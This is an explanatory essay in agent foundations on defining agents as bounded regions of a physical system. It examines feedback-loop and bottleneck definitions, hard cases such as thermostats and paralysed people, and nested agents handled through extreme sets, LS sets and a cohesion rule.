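# Picking out agents as bounded regions of a physical system, and the problem of nested agents

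## The problem of finding an agent in a physical system

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a dog, a bacterium swimming towards food, or perhaps an ant colony or a firm. A physical description of the world lists particles or fields, their states, and the laws by which those states change, but it doesn't label any agents. The laws are also the same inside a dog as in the air around it. Finding an agent in a physical system means using such a description to pick out a bounded region that can be called the agent. This problem belongs to agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they can reason and act while being parts of the world they act on. One proposal is to define an agent as a connected region whose boundary is crossed by a feedback loop. Another uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the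 inside and the outside statistically independent. Both definitions need to allow for the fact that agents seem to contain other agents, as an ant colony contains ants.

Most theories of agents assume from the start that there is an agent. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, begins with someone who has beliefs, preferences and a set of options. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, begins with an agent that acts on an environment and receives observations and rewards from it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) describes the structure such models share. At every time step $t$, one random variable, $M_t$, represents the agent or its memory, another, $E_t$, represents the environment, and the two influence each other from step to step. Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, are a special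 case. Such a model can't be used to ask whether the system contains an agent at time $t$, because it includes $M_t$ at every $t$ by construction.

The modeller chooses where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, draw it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts even the computation of the reward as part of the environment, because the agent must not be able to change it at will, and allows different boundaries for different purposes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, studies what happens when people formulate the same learning problem with different boundaries. If a neural network processes the observations, the agent can include all of the network's layers or only the last few.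 Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) report in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even basic quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on this choice. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the boundary may even shift during learning, as the agent's control grows.

An engineer can tolerate this freedom because she knows which program she wrote, but someone who has only the physics lacks that knowledge. Biehl states the difficulty by comparing two volumes of space, one with a human in it and one without. The same laws hold in both, yet the one without the human is usually much less dangerous, and a physicalist has to explain the difference.

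### The substrate

The substrate is the whole physical system in which one looks for agents. Model it as a finite set of cells. A cell is the smallest unit of the model, such as a site on a grid or a single variable, and has nothing to do with biology (a biological cell is a "living cell"). Each cell $j$ has a state $x_j(t)$ at each time step, and a fixed rule gives the chances of its next state:

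$$P\big(x_j(t+1)\mid x_{N(j)}(t)\big)$$

Here $N(j)$ is the set of cells whose present states can affect the probabilities for $j$'s next state. If $i$ belongs to $N(j)$, there is a link from $i$ to $j$, meaning that changing only the present state of $i$ can change those probabilities. The law is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1. In Conway's Game of Life, a well-known example, the cells are the squares of a grid, each on or off, and $N(j)$ consists of square $j$ and its eight neighbours.

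A region is a set of cells that is neither empty nor the whole substrate. The whole substrate is excluded because an agent needs something to act on. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) likewise treats an agent as always a subsystem of something larger. A region is connected if one can get from any of its cells to any other by following links, in either direction, without leaving the region. A region's boundary is the set of links with one end inside it and one end outside, and its boundary capacity is the total strength of those links. A feedback loop is a chain of influence in which a change passes through other cells and returns to where it began.

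Suppose four cells have the links $a \to b$, $b \to c$, $c \to a$ and $c \to d$. Then $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a feedback loop. Cell $d$ is not on any loop, because it influences no other cell. The region $\{c, d\}$ is connected, and two links cross its boundary, $b \to c$ coming in and $c \to a$ going out. The region $\{a, d\}$ is not connected, because every path from $a$ to $d$ goes through $c$.

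A system of $n$ cells has $2^n - 2$ regions, so four cells give 14 and a hundred give more than $10^{30}$. The update rule does not single out any of these regions. A boundary theory is a rule for picking out a few of them.

Biehl, who works with substrates of this type, gives some reasons for keeping them so bare. Their laws are more or less the same everywhere, which is the feature of physics that makes agents puzzling. They do not presuppose energy or work, so if agents turn out to need something of the sort, we will have discovered this rather than assumed it. A computer can also run them. However, somebody has already chosen the cells. Abel and colleagues cite work by Kenton and others on discovering agents in causal models, in which one choice of variables reveals an agent and another equally plausible choice does not. In a theory that starts from given cells, which agents are found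 likewise depends on the choice of cells.

### A bacterium in a drop of water

Suppose a bacterium is in a drop of water with sugar more concentrated on one side. We can divide the drop into tiny cubes, each a cell of the substrate whose state records the molecules in it. The sugar concentration at the bacterium's surface affects its receptors, the receptors affect how its flagella (the filaments it swims with) rotate, the rotation moves the bacterium, and the movement changes the concentration at its surface. These effects form a feedback loop that runs partly through the water.

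A boundary theory should specify which cubes are inside. The flagella stick out beyond the membrane, which looks like the obvious boundary, and a thin film of water travels with the bacterium. The theory should also specify what crosses the boundary and which of those exchanges matter. Sugar and ions go in, waste and heat come out, and the flagella push on the water. Another problem is uniqueness, since one could draw the boundary around the receptors and flagellar motors alone, around everything within the membrane, or around the bacterium and its film of water. Each of these has an inside, an outside and exchanges between them, and it's far from clear that a formal rule would select the one a biologist would choose.

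Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, handle much of this case by looking for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The bacterium's metabolism and membrane both belong to such a network. The bacterium also depends on the source of its sugar, but that source stays outside the network because it does not depend on the bacterium. They leave open whether features of an environment that do depend on the agent, as a beaver's dam depends on the beaver, are part of the agent.

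### Tests for a boundary theory

A boundary theory must not assume the agent it is meant to find. Barandiaran and colleagues argue for this with a regress. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary were drawn the same way, it too would need an observer. That observer is also an agent, so another observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues ideally want a definition that one could apply "almost automatically" to a simulation whose variables carry no labels such as "sensor", "motor" or "reward".

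Abel and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify an agent independently of an observer. In an example they take from Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which may count as part of the perceiver or as one more object, depending on what the person is doing. They argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that choosing one is an arbitrary commitment, part of what they call a reference frame. But one plausible boundary could still be better than the others, and they present their argument as philosophical, with a formal definition of frames and a proof still to come. They also mention graph cuts and Markov blankets as ways to make a boundary precise, and ask for principles for choosing a frame. A boundary theory would be one such principle. Someone would still have to choose the theory, but only once for all substrates, whereas the modeller in reinforcement learning chooses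 a boundary afresh for every robot, and this is probably as much independence from the observer as one can reasonably ask for.

The theory also has to exclude sets of cells that are not agents, such as half a bacterium plus a speck of water from the far side of the drop. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) uses connectedness to exclude such scattered sets. Connectedness alone excludes little, though, since any blob of water in the drop is connected. Rocks are harder to exclude than blobs because forces between a rock's parts hold it together. Soap bubbles raise the same difficulty for Biehl, who looks for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. A soap bubble fits that description, and he concludes that such patterns are entities, only some of which are agents. A theory may count rocks and bubbles as bounded things and use a further condition to deny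 them agency. But if it equates bounded regions with agents, its criterion for a bounded region has to exclude them.

Agents also move and replace their matter. A glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life, travels across the grid and after several steps occupies none of the squares it started on, yet people still call it the same glider. A bacterium swims and exchanges its molecules for new ones. Since a region is a fixed set of cells, a boundary theory needs a way to link different regions at different times to the same agent. Biehl supports this requirement with what he calls the non-preclusion argument, a general rule that a definition is wrong if it rules out something known agents do. For example, if a green agent exists, a definition under which all agents are blue is wrong.

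Finally, the theory should account for parts and wholes. Barzegar and colleagues accept both the ant and the anthill as agents, each in the appropriate context, so they call their account perspectival. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several levels of organisation at once (metabolic, immune, neural and social), and allow that different organisations may overlap in their material. The theory need not choose a single level, but it does need to specify how the regions it picks out are related. Without that, it could list the ant, the anthill, and the anthill minus one leg of one ant as separate agents, which would not be useful.

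### Three conditions for agency

A good boundary is not enough to make something an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed a range of existing definitions and drew from them three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

Individuality requires that the system define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. Normativity requires that the system regulate this interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, whereas a bacterium can fail to find sugar. Their test cases show how the conditions come apart:

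| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Living cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits it | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor, as regards the tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food to sustain its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

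The gas fails at the start because the container, and nothing about the gas, limits it in space.

Asymmetry gave them the most trouble. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is surely acting. They considered measuring which side's changes statistically precede the other's, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost the same for most of the way down. They settled on modulation. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which the two interact:

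$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p = H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since each side drives the other. The asymmetry comes from the equation for $\Delta p$, in which the system changes one of the conditions of the interaction during some interval $T$. The diver's muscles do this at the cliff's edge when they send a standing body into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. This brings back the observer they wanted to do without.

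A boundary theory addresses individuality, though it may deliver less than they ask. A rule that computes the boundary from the pattern of links needs no outside observer, but it does not show that the system maintains the boundary by its own activity. The theory can account for at most part of asymmetry. A feedback loop through the boundary guarantees that influence goes out and comes back, but the loop runs through the environment as much as through the agent, and nothing in it marks one side as the source. They themselves say that sensorimotor coupling alone is too weak for agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) goes further and argues that interaction between agent and environment at a single level leads either to circular causation or to an infinite regress, and cannot explain how an action begins. A boundary theory does not address normativity. One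 can know exactly where a thermostat ends and still not know whether it has a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the description of a device whose goal is 20 degrees.

### Where, whether and how many

The question "What are the agents in this system?" often combines several others: where a boundary lies, whether what it encloses is an agent, and how many agents there are. Answering one can leave the others open. The soap bubble has a sharp boundary but is not an agent. Bohr's person with the stick is clearly an agent, and the only doubt is where the person ends. For the anthill, we may know the outline of every ant and of the hill, and agree that the ants and the hill all act, but still not know whether to count a thousand agents, one, or a thousand and one.

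The order of the conditions also matters. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for asymmetry and normativity, because those two need a system to belong to. Counting agents requires a rule for regions that share cells, as well as boundaries and a judgment about whether each one encloses an agent. Two bacteria at opposite ends of the drop are two agents under any sensible rule. But if a theory also picks out each bacterium with its film of water, and each without its flagella, it has picked out six regions. Anyone counting agents then has to decide which of the six are different agents and which are the same agent with the boundary drawn differently.

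## A connected region crossed by a feedback loop

The bacterium in the drop senses sugar, swims, and so changes the concentration it senses next. The loop-crossing condition requires an agent to be a connected region with a feedback loop of this kind, one that leaves the region and comes back. Applying the condition requires only the list of links between cells. It doesn't require identifying goals, sensors or rewards, so it works on a simulation with unlabelled variables, as Barandiaran and colleagues wanted.

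### The formal statement

Let $V$ be the set of all cells, and write $i \to j$ for a link from $i$ to $j$. A region $R$ meets the loop-crossing condition if it satisfies two clauses:

- Connectedness clause: $R$ is connected.
- Loop clause: some directed cycle $v_0 \to v_1 \to \dots \to v_k = v_0$ has at least one cell in $R$ and at least one cell outside $R$.

A directed cycle follows each link in the link's own direction, whereas connectedness ignores direction.

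Checking every cycle is slow, because a network can have a vast number of them, but there is a quicker test. A strongly connected component is a set of cells that can all influence one another, directly or through a chain of links, and that one cannot enlarge without losing this property. Every cell belongs to exactly one component, which may contain nothing else. The loop clause holds exactly when some component $C$ straddles the boundary of $R$:

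$$C \cap R \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad C \setminus R \neq \emptyset$$

To see why, suppose first that a cycle has cells on both sides of the boundary. Each cell on the cycle can influence every other, so they all belong to one component, which therefore straddles the boundary. Conversely, suppose that a component straddles the boundary, with $u$ inside $R$ and $v$ outside. A chain of links leads from $u$ to $v$, and some link $x \to y$ in that chain leaves $R$. Links also lead from $y$ to $v$, from $v$ back to $u$, and from $u$ to $x$, so there is a route from $y$ to $x$. The shortest such route, together with the link $x \to y$, is a cycle with cells on both sides.

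A region therefore fails the loop clause only if it consists of whole components. In a substrate with $n$ cells and $m$ components, $2^m - 2$ of the $2^n - 2$ regions fail. If every cell can influence every other, then $m = 1$ and no region fails, so only the connectedness clause excludes any regions.

The earlier example, with links $a \to b$, $b \to c$, $c \to a$ and $c \to d$, has components $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{d\}$. Of its 14 regions, three are not connected ($\{a,d\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$) and two consist of whole components ($\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{d\}$). The other nine meet the condition. Oddly, $\{a,b,c\}$ fails even though it contains the only loop, because the loop never leaves it. The region $\{c,d\}$ passes even though $d$ influences nothing, because the loop only has to go through some cell of the region.

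The loop clause excludes anything that only sends or only receives. A beacon shining into empty space affects its surroundings, but those effects never come back to it. The clause also excludes closed systems, which have no links across their boundary. The connectedness clause excludes scattered parts such as $\{a,d\}$. By definition, the whole substrate is not a region, and it would fail the loop clause anyway because a loop would have nothing outside it to pass through.

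Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, drew networks of this kind as arrows between variables. He then added an arrow wherever two arrows joined head to tail, and repeated this until there were none left to add. Two cells are in the same strongly connected component if the finished diagram has arrows between them in both directions.

Ashby also pointed out that an effect can be present in some states and absent in others. Suppose the next value of $y$ is $2uy - z$. Then $u$ affects $y$ only when $y$ is not 0. A link exists if there is an effect in at least one state, so a network can contain a cycle whose links are never active in the right order for a change to travel all the way round. The loop clause accepts such a cycle, so it is more lenient than the idea of feedback behind it.

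### The case for feedback

Alex Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, and which in this way moves the larger system towards a target in a wide variety of environments. Flint compares two driverless cars. If a car only has to follow one precisely known route, an engineer can hard-code every turn. If there are other vehicles on the road in unknown positions, the car has to adjust to what its sensors detect, and what they detect depends partly on what the car has just done.

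The adjustment can be as crude as a thermostat turning on the heater when the room is too cold. It can also involve a search, as when the car simulates what would happen under each candidate plan. Flint observes that such a search is itself a feedback loop, since it repeatedly improves a plan, and it runs inside the larger loop between the car and the traffic. A tree, as far as anyone knows, does no searching, yet it grows less where something blocks the light, regrows lost limbs, and changes its roots when its water source moves. All of these systems except the hard-coded car have feedback, but only some have beliefs and plans, which is a good reason to start from feedback when defining agents in a way that includes simple ones.

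However, the loop clause is much weaker than Flint's requirement that feedback move a system towards a target. It requires only that influence return to its source. Even the hard-coded car satisfies it, because its tyres push on the road and the road pushes back. Most physical contact is mutual in this way. So in a fine-grained model of ordinary matter, nearly all the cells will belong to one strongly connected component, and the clause will exclude almost nothing. It will exclude more in a coarse model that leaves out weak or irrelevant influences, but somebody has to decide which influences those are.

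*The ground of optimization* (2020), another essay by Flint, avoids dividing the world into agent and environment. He calls a physically closed system an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it. One example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes one of their walls overnight, the builders put it back. The chamber as a whole is an optimizing system, but it fails the loop-crossing condition because nothing crosses the chamber's walls, while each builder meets the condition. Flint's definition can therefore identify a process that pursues a target without identifying which agent is pursuing it. A boundary theory is supposed to identify that agent.

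### Bartha's definition

Tamas Bartha proposed an explicit version of the loop-crossing idea in an "agent ontology" that he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The post is an informal list of definitions followed by short deductions, with no experiments or worked examples. Bartha wants to show that agents survive by surprising their surroundings, so he needs a boundary between an agent and its surroundings that the surprise can cross.

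He begins with information flow, a sequence of events in which each event could not have happened without the one before it. A channel is the physical medium, a part of space, whose changes make up those events. An interface is a plane that divides a channel in two and has no state of its own. Physical constraints set its bandwidth, the fastest rate at which information can cross it. The bottleneck of a channel is the interface with the smallest bandwidth. A node is where channels overlap, and an event happens there only once all its sufficient conditions are in place. A feedback loop is a channel that closes on itself, in which every point acts as a node.

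An agent is then a contiguous, finite part of space whose boundary surface has the smallest area among the bottlenecks of a feedback loop. The rest of the loop is the agent's environment. Unlike the bare loop-crossing condition, this definition requires the boundary to be at a bottleneck and the agent to be finite. The definition mentions both bandwidth and area, but Bartha does not explain how they relate. The most natural reading is that bandwidth determines the bottlenecks and area is used to choose between them if there are several.

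Bartha also argues that an existing loop always has a cut that fits the definition of an agent, and that there is no cut without a loop. If so, an agent lasts exactly as long as its loop. He infers that every agent must eventually end, because it has finitely many possible states and the environment will in time have "learned" it, after which no surprise crosses the boundary and the loop stops.

The argument that every loop has a boundary is incomplete. Every finite loop has a weakest cut, but it may have several that are equally weak, and the piece that a cut encloses may not be unique. Bartha's account of more capable agents raises a related problem. He gives them a figure-eight structure, with an outer loop between the environment and the agent's physical state and an inner loop between its physical and mental states. The inner loop is also a feedback loop with its own bottleneck. By his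 definition, then, whatever part of the body holds the mental state could be an agent whose environment is the rest of the body. He leaves distributed and hierarchical agents to future work.

His later writing is more cautious. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment* keeps the loop through the agent and part of its environment, and adds that the loop's continued operation must depend on its own activity. It also requires "sustained mutual surprisal", meaning that each side remains partly unpredictable to the other across the bottleneck. A related preprint, *Agency Requires Mutual Surprisal*, explicitly presents this as a necessary condition, which is weaker than a definition because something can meet it without being an agent.

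### Seven cells

A small example makes it easier to see what these rules select. Take seven cells, $a$ to $g$, with nine links, all of them two-way:

| Links | Strength of each |
|---|---|
| $a$–$b$, $b$–$c$, $a$–$c$ | 3 |
| $d$–$e$, $e$–$f$, $d$–$f$ | 3 |
| $c$–$d$ (the bridge) | $w = 3$ |
| $g$–$a$, $g$–$f$ | 1 |

The cells form two tight triangles, $abc$ and $def$, with a strong bridge between them. The cell $g$ has a weak link to each triangle. We count a two-way link once when adding up strengths.

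Every cell can influence every other, so there is only one strongly connected component and every region satisfies the loop clause. The regions that meet the whole condition are therefore exactly the connected ones. Without $g$, there are 7 inside each triangle and 16 that use the bridge, which makes 30. With $g$, there are 11 that contain both $c$ and $d$ (not counting the whole substrate) and 21 that do not, which makes 32. The bare condition thus admits 62 of the 126 regions, including $\{b\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{a,g,f\}$, and does not rank them. Rules that compare boundary strengths, which the bare condition ignores, can shorten this list.

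Bartha works in continuous space, so applying his definition to this network takes some interpretation. Suppose that link strength stands for bandwidth, area plays no role, and the outer ring $g$–$a$–$c$–$d$–$f$–$g$ is the feedback loop. Dividing the ring requires cutting two of its five links, which can be chosen in ten ways. Cutting $g$–$a$ and $f$–$g$ removes a total strength of 2, and the other nine choices remove 4 or 6. Since $b$ and $e$ stay attached to their triangles, the weakest cut separates $g$ from the other six cells. This would remain the weakest cut for any bridge strength $w$ above 1.

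Other loops give different answers. The triangle $abc$ is also a feedback loop, and its three links are equally strong, so cutting off $a$, $b$ or $c$ gives the same value, 6, on that loop. Each two-way link is also a loop of two cells. The seven cells have 21 loops in all if we count each direction round a ring separately, so a definition that refers to "a feedback loop" has to specify which one. Ashby similarly observed that four parts that all affect one another have twenty circuits between them. He argued that even knowing the properties of all twenty would not give complete information about the system, and that one has to study it as a whole. This suggests measuring every link that crosses a region's boundary, rather than one loop at a time.

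### Which side is the agent

The weakest cut of the outer ring has $g$ on one side and the two triangles on the other. The condition doesn't determine whether $g$ is the agent and the triangles its environment, or the reverse, because both sides are connected and the same loop crosses their shared boundary. A region satisfies the loop clause whenever its complement does, since a cycle with cells inside and outside $R$ also has cells outside and inside $V \setminus R$. The condition can therefore tell a qualifying region from its complement only when the complement is disconnected. For 42 of the 62 regions in the example, the complement also meets the condition.

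The same puzzle arises with a thermostat. We usually think of it as controlling the room's temperature, but that temperature also controls the thermostat's state, and one could describe the room as the agent.

Bartha's requirement that an agent be finite is meant to settle which side is the agent. If a finite body is in infinite space, only the body can be the agent. But in the seven-cell example both sides are finite, so the requirement excludes neither. Bartha assumes that the space around an agent is infinite or practically infinite, but a practically infinite space is still finite. He also defines the environment as the part of the loop outside the agent, which can be small. When two people talk, the loop between them runs through two bodies and some air, and each person is the other's environment. That may be acceptable, since both are agents, but it isn't acceptable for a person and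 a thermostat.

Size is a poor guide in any case, and *The ground of optimization* contains a better one. Flint asks how well one can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part being optimized. When a robot moves a vase, one can usually disturb the vase a good deal and the robot will still get it to the right place, but many small changes to the robot would stop it working. The test gives the expected answer for a thermostat. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature returns to its old value, but if they bend the sensor slightly, the room settles at a different temperature. The test requires a target and some experiments on the system, so one can't carry it out with the list of links alone. It also doesn't always give an answer. Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of a growing tree is optimizing and which part is being optimized.

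### Hard cases

A thermostat meets the loop-crossing condition as long as its parts are connected. Whether this is a mistake depends on how simple a system one is willing to call an agent. A simple thermostat has no memory, and its output follows directly from the present temperature. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* puts such reactive systems in the lowest of its three classes, below systems whose internal states give them a memory. Bartha's requirement of surprise would probably exclude the thermostat, since someone who knew its input could predict its output. But surprise depends on what the predictor knows. In a deterministic substrate, someone who knew a person's full state and everything that reached them could predict their behaviour too.

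A candle flame also meets the loop-crossing condition. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, which feeds the flame. The heat also makes the air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. Bartha's later conditions do not clearly exclude the flame, because the loop continues only because the flame keeps burning, and its flicker in moving air is hard to predict. Those conditions are meant only to be necessary, so the flame doesn't refute them, but it does count against using them, or the loop-crossing condition alone, to define an agent.

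Two bodies in orbit pull on each other, so each meets the loop clause. Ashby describes a dispute about a similar case. Mathematicians who define feedback as mutual influence have to say that it exists between the position and the momentum of a pendulum. People who build machines find this "somewhat mystical" and want to see a wire or a nerve that carries the effect back. The mathematicians reply that a theory that depends on visible connections would be chaotic. Ashby thought the exact definition of feedback was nowhere important, but it is important if it determines whether the Moon is an agent. Flint excludes orbiting bodies because a satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge. The bacterium will turn back towards the sugar if it is knocked off course. Applying this test again requires knowing how the system behaves, as well as which parts affect which.

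Half a brain plus some air is a worse problem, because an agent is present but the condition allows the wrong boundary. The region could consist of the left half of someone's brain, a strip of tissue leading to the left ear, and the air beside that ear. It is connected, and a feedback loop crosses its boundary because signals go from the left half of the brain to the right half and back. It therefore meets the condition, just as the whole person does. A rule that favours weak boundaries should exclude this region, since its boundary cuts through the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves.

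Suppose a person is awake and can hear but is completely paralysed. In a model that includes only senses, nerves and muscles, sound affects the person but the person affects nothing outside. The person as a whole therefore fails the loop clause. Parts of their brain still pass, because loops connect them to other parts of the brain, just as $\{a\}$ passed in the four-cell example and $\{a,b,c\}$ did not. If the model includes heat, the person passes because the body warms the room and the room's temperature affects the body, but a corpse would pass for the same reason. A more promising reply is that links record what can happen in any possible state of the system. Under this rule, a sleeping person still has a link from brain to muscles, and so does a paralysed person who might recover. But the reply fails when the paralysis is permanent, and it seems wrong that whether someone is an agent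 should depend on their prognosis.

### Spatial or causal connectedness

The remaining hard cases are a swarm of bees and a firm, whose parts do not touch. Bartha's definition requires a contiguous part of space, which appears to exclude them, yet he lists a corporation among the agents his ontology should help to examine. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment* tests any definition of agency by whether it covers RNA, bacteria, humans and corporations, and its own structural condition does not require contiguity.

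Connectedness here is defined by causal links rather than spatial position. In a fine-grained model the difference largely disappears, because influence passes only between neighbouring cells. In the Game of Life, for example, a region is connected only if one can cross it by moving between adjacent squares. A swarm of bees modelled this way is connected only if the region includes enough of the air between them. A firm's region would have to include the cables that carry its messages, which also carry other firms' messages.

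A coarser model, which treats each bee as one cell and leaves out the air, gives a different result. If one bee's movement affects what another bee does, the model has a direct link between them, so the swarm is connected. The physical facts are the same in both models, but the coarse one reduces the chain from bee to air to bee to a single link.

If we kept the fine-grained model but allowed the parts of an agent to be connected through cells outside it, the clause would admit the swarm without the air, but it would no longer exclude scattered parts, which was its purpose. In the seven-cell example, a chain of links joins every pair of cells, so all 126 regions would count as connected instead of 62. In the drop of water, half a bacterium and a distant speck of water would count as connected through the water between them.

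*Unsupervised agent discovery* gives a reason not to require that an agent's parts touch. It argues that if we expect agents to be physically bounded, we may overlook one whose parts are spread out, and that this is more dangerous than seeing an agent where there is none. Its approach groups variables by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This can find a distributed system without a map of where its parts are. But variables can share a lot of information without affecting each other, as two radios tuned to the same station do.

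Direct causal links between cells of a suitable size seem the best choice. They allow a firm to be one region and treat the two radios as separate. However, cell size affects which agents one finds, so anyone who claims that a swarm is an agent should also specify the scale at which it is connected.

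## When candidate regions nest, stay apart or overlap

Under the loop-crossing condition, two agents can share cells although neither contains the other. In the seven-cell example, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ both meet the condition, and they overlap in $b$. In the drop of water, the region made up of the bacterium's body and flagella overlaps with the region made up of its body and film of water. Such overlaps are hard to avoid, because if a substrate has three or more cells that can all influence one another, some cell $y$ has links with two others, $x$ and $z$, and then $\{x,y\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ both meet the condition. Even in the four-cell example, ten of the 36 pairs of qualifying regions overlap.

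Mathematicians call a collection of sets a laminar family if any two of the sets are either nested or disjoint. An anthill and its ants form a laminar family. Either of two extra rules guarantees that the agents in a substrate do too. The thin-boundary rule compares a region with the smaller regions inside it, and the cohesion rule compares it with the larger sets around it. The guarantee still holds when either rule is combined with the loop-crossing condition, because removing members from a laminar family leaves it laminar.

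### The thin-boundary rule

Write $d(X)$ for the boundary capacity of $X$, and suppose for now that every link is equally strong in both directions. A region $X$ qualifies under the thin-boundary rule if

$$d(Y) > d(X)\quad\text{for every non-empty } Y \subsetneq X$$

So the region is connected more weakly to its surroundings than any smaller part of it is to everything outside that part. A single cell qualifies because it has no smaller part. Unlike the bottlenecks in Bartha's agent ontology, $d(X)$ includes every link that crosses the boundary, not only those on one loop.

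To see why two qualifying regions can't overlap, take any two regions $A$ and $B$. Let $A \setminus B$ be the part of $A$ outside $B$, and $B \setminus A$ the part of $B$ outside $A$. Then

$$d(A) + d(B) \;\ge\; d(A\setminus B) + d(B\setminus A)$$

We can check this link by link. A link between the shared part and a cell outside both regions counts twice on the left and not at all on the right. Every other link counts the same number of times on both sides. For example, a link between the shared part and $A \setminus B$ crosses the boundary of $B$ on the left and the boundary of $A \setminus B$ on the right.

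Suppose that $A$ and $B$ both qualify and overlap. Since neither contains the other, $A \setminus B$ is a non-empty smaller part of $A$, so $d(A \setminus B) > d(A)$, and likewise $d(B \setminus A) > d(B)$. Adding these gives $d(A \setminus B) + d(B \setminus A) > d(A) + d(B)$, which contradicts the inequality. Any two qualifying regions are therefore nested or disjoint.

The rule also makes the connectedness clause redundant. If $X$ consisted of two pieces $Y$ and $Z$ with no link between them, $d(X)$ would equal $d(Y) + d(Z)$, which is at least $d(Y)$, so $X$ would not qualify. The loop clause is almost redundant too, because any two-way link across the boundary is a loop. The clause excludes only regions with no links to the outside.

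The list of qualifying regions is short. We can arrange a laminar family as a tree, with the single cells at the tips and each larger set at the point where its parts join. A tree with $n$ tips has at most $n - 1$ such points, so a laminar family on $n$ cells has at most $2n - 1$ members. *Steiner Cut Dominants* (2022) cites this bound as well known. One of those members would be the whole substrate, which is not a region, so at most $2n - 2$ regions can qualify. For a hundred cells, the limit is 198.

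Graph theorists already use this rule. They call the qualifying sets extreme sets, and study them to work out where to add links to make a network harder to disconnect. *Augmenting Edge Connectivity via Isolating Cuts* (2021) gives a randomised algorithm for finding the whole tree of extreme sets, and *Edge Connectivity Augmentation in Near-Linear Time* (2022) reduces the running time to little more than proportional to the number of links. With these algorithms, someone could apply the rule to a large substrate without checking every region.

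### LS sets

The same idea reached the social sciences from electronics. Borgatti, Everett and Shirey (1990), in *LS Sets, Lambda Sets and Other Cohesive Subsets*, trace it to Luccio and Sami, who in 1969 wanted to distribute electronic components over several chips with as few connections between chips as possible. A set of components that satisfies the thin-boundary rule belongs on one chip, because any part of it would need more outside connections on its own. Lawler named these LS sets after the two engineers, and in 1983 Seidman proposed them as a formal model of a cohesive social group.

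Seidman also proved an equivalent form of the rule that is easier to picture. A set is an LS set exactly when each of its smaller parts has more links to the rest of the set than to outsiders. If we divide $X$ into parts $Y$ and $Z$, the links from $Y$ to outside $X$ count in both $d(Y)$ and $d(X)$, so they cancel when we compare the two. So $d(Y) > d(X)$ if and only if $Y$ and $Z$ have more links with each other than $Z$ has with the outside. Since $Z$ can be any smaller part, the two forms agree.

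Borgatti and colleagues infer that an LS set contains no splinter group with more "allegiance" to outsiders than to the group, and that the set should therefore be fairly stable over time. The equivalent form also rules out a region made of half a brain and some air, which the loop-crossing condition wrongly admitted. The air beside the ear has far more contact with the surrounding air than with the ear, so part of the region belongs with the outside.

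Borgatti and colleagues found LS sets too rare in real data to be of much practical use, and proposed lambda sets as a looser alternative. Disconnecting any two members of a lambda set from each other requires removing more links than disconnecting any member from an outsider. Every LS set is a lambda set, and lambda sets never partly overlap. However, the routes between two members may run entirely through outsiders, so a lambda set can consist of two people who have never met but have several friends in common. Such a set would fail the connectedness clause, which is a good reason not to use lambda sets for agents.

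### The cohesion rule

The cohesion rule measures how hard it is to cut a region in two. Divide a set $X$ into two non-empty parts, $S$ and $T$, and let $s(S,T)$ be the total strength of the links between them. The weakest internal cut of $X$ has strength

$$m(X) = \min_{S,T}\, s(S,T)$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of dividing $X$. Links between $X$ and the outside don't count. Since one can't divide a single cell, set $m = 0$ for it. A region $X$ qualifies under the cohesion rule if

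$$m(X) > m(U)\quad\text{for every } U \supsetneq X$$

including the case where $U$ is the whole substrate. Adding any further cells to a qualifying region, however one chooses them, gives a set that is easier to cut.

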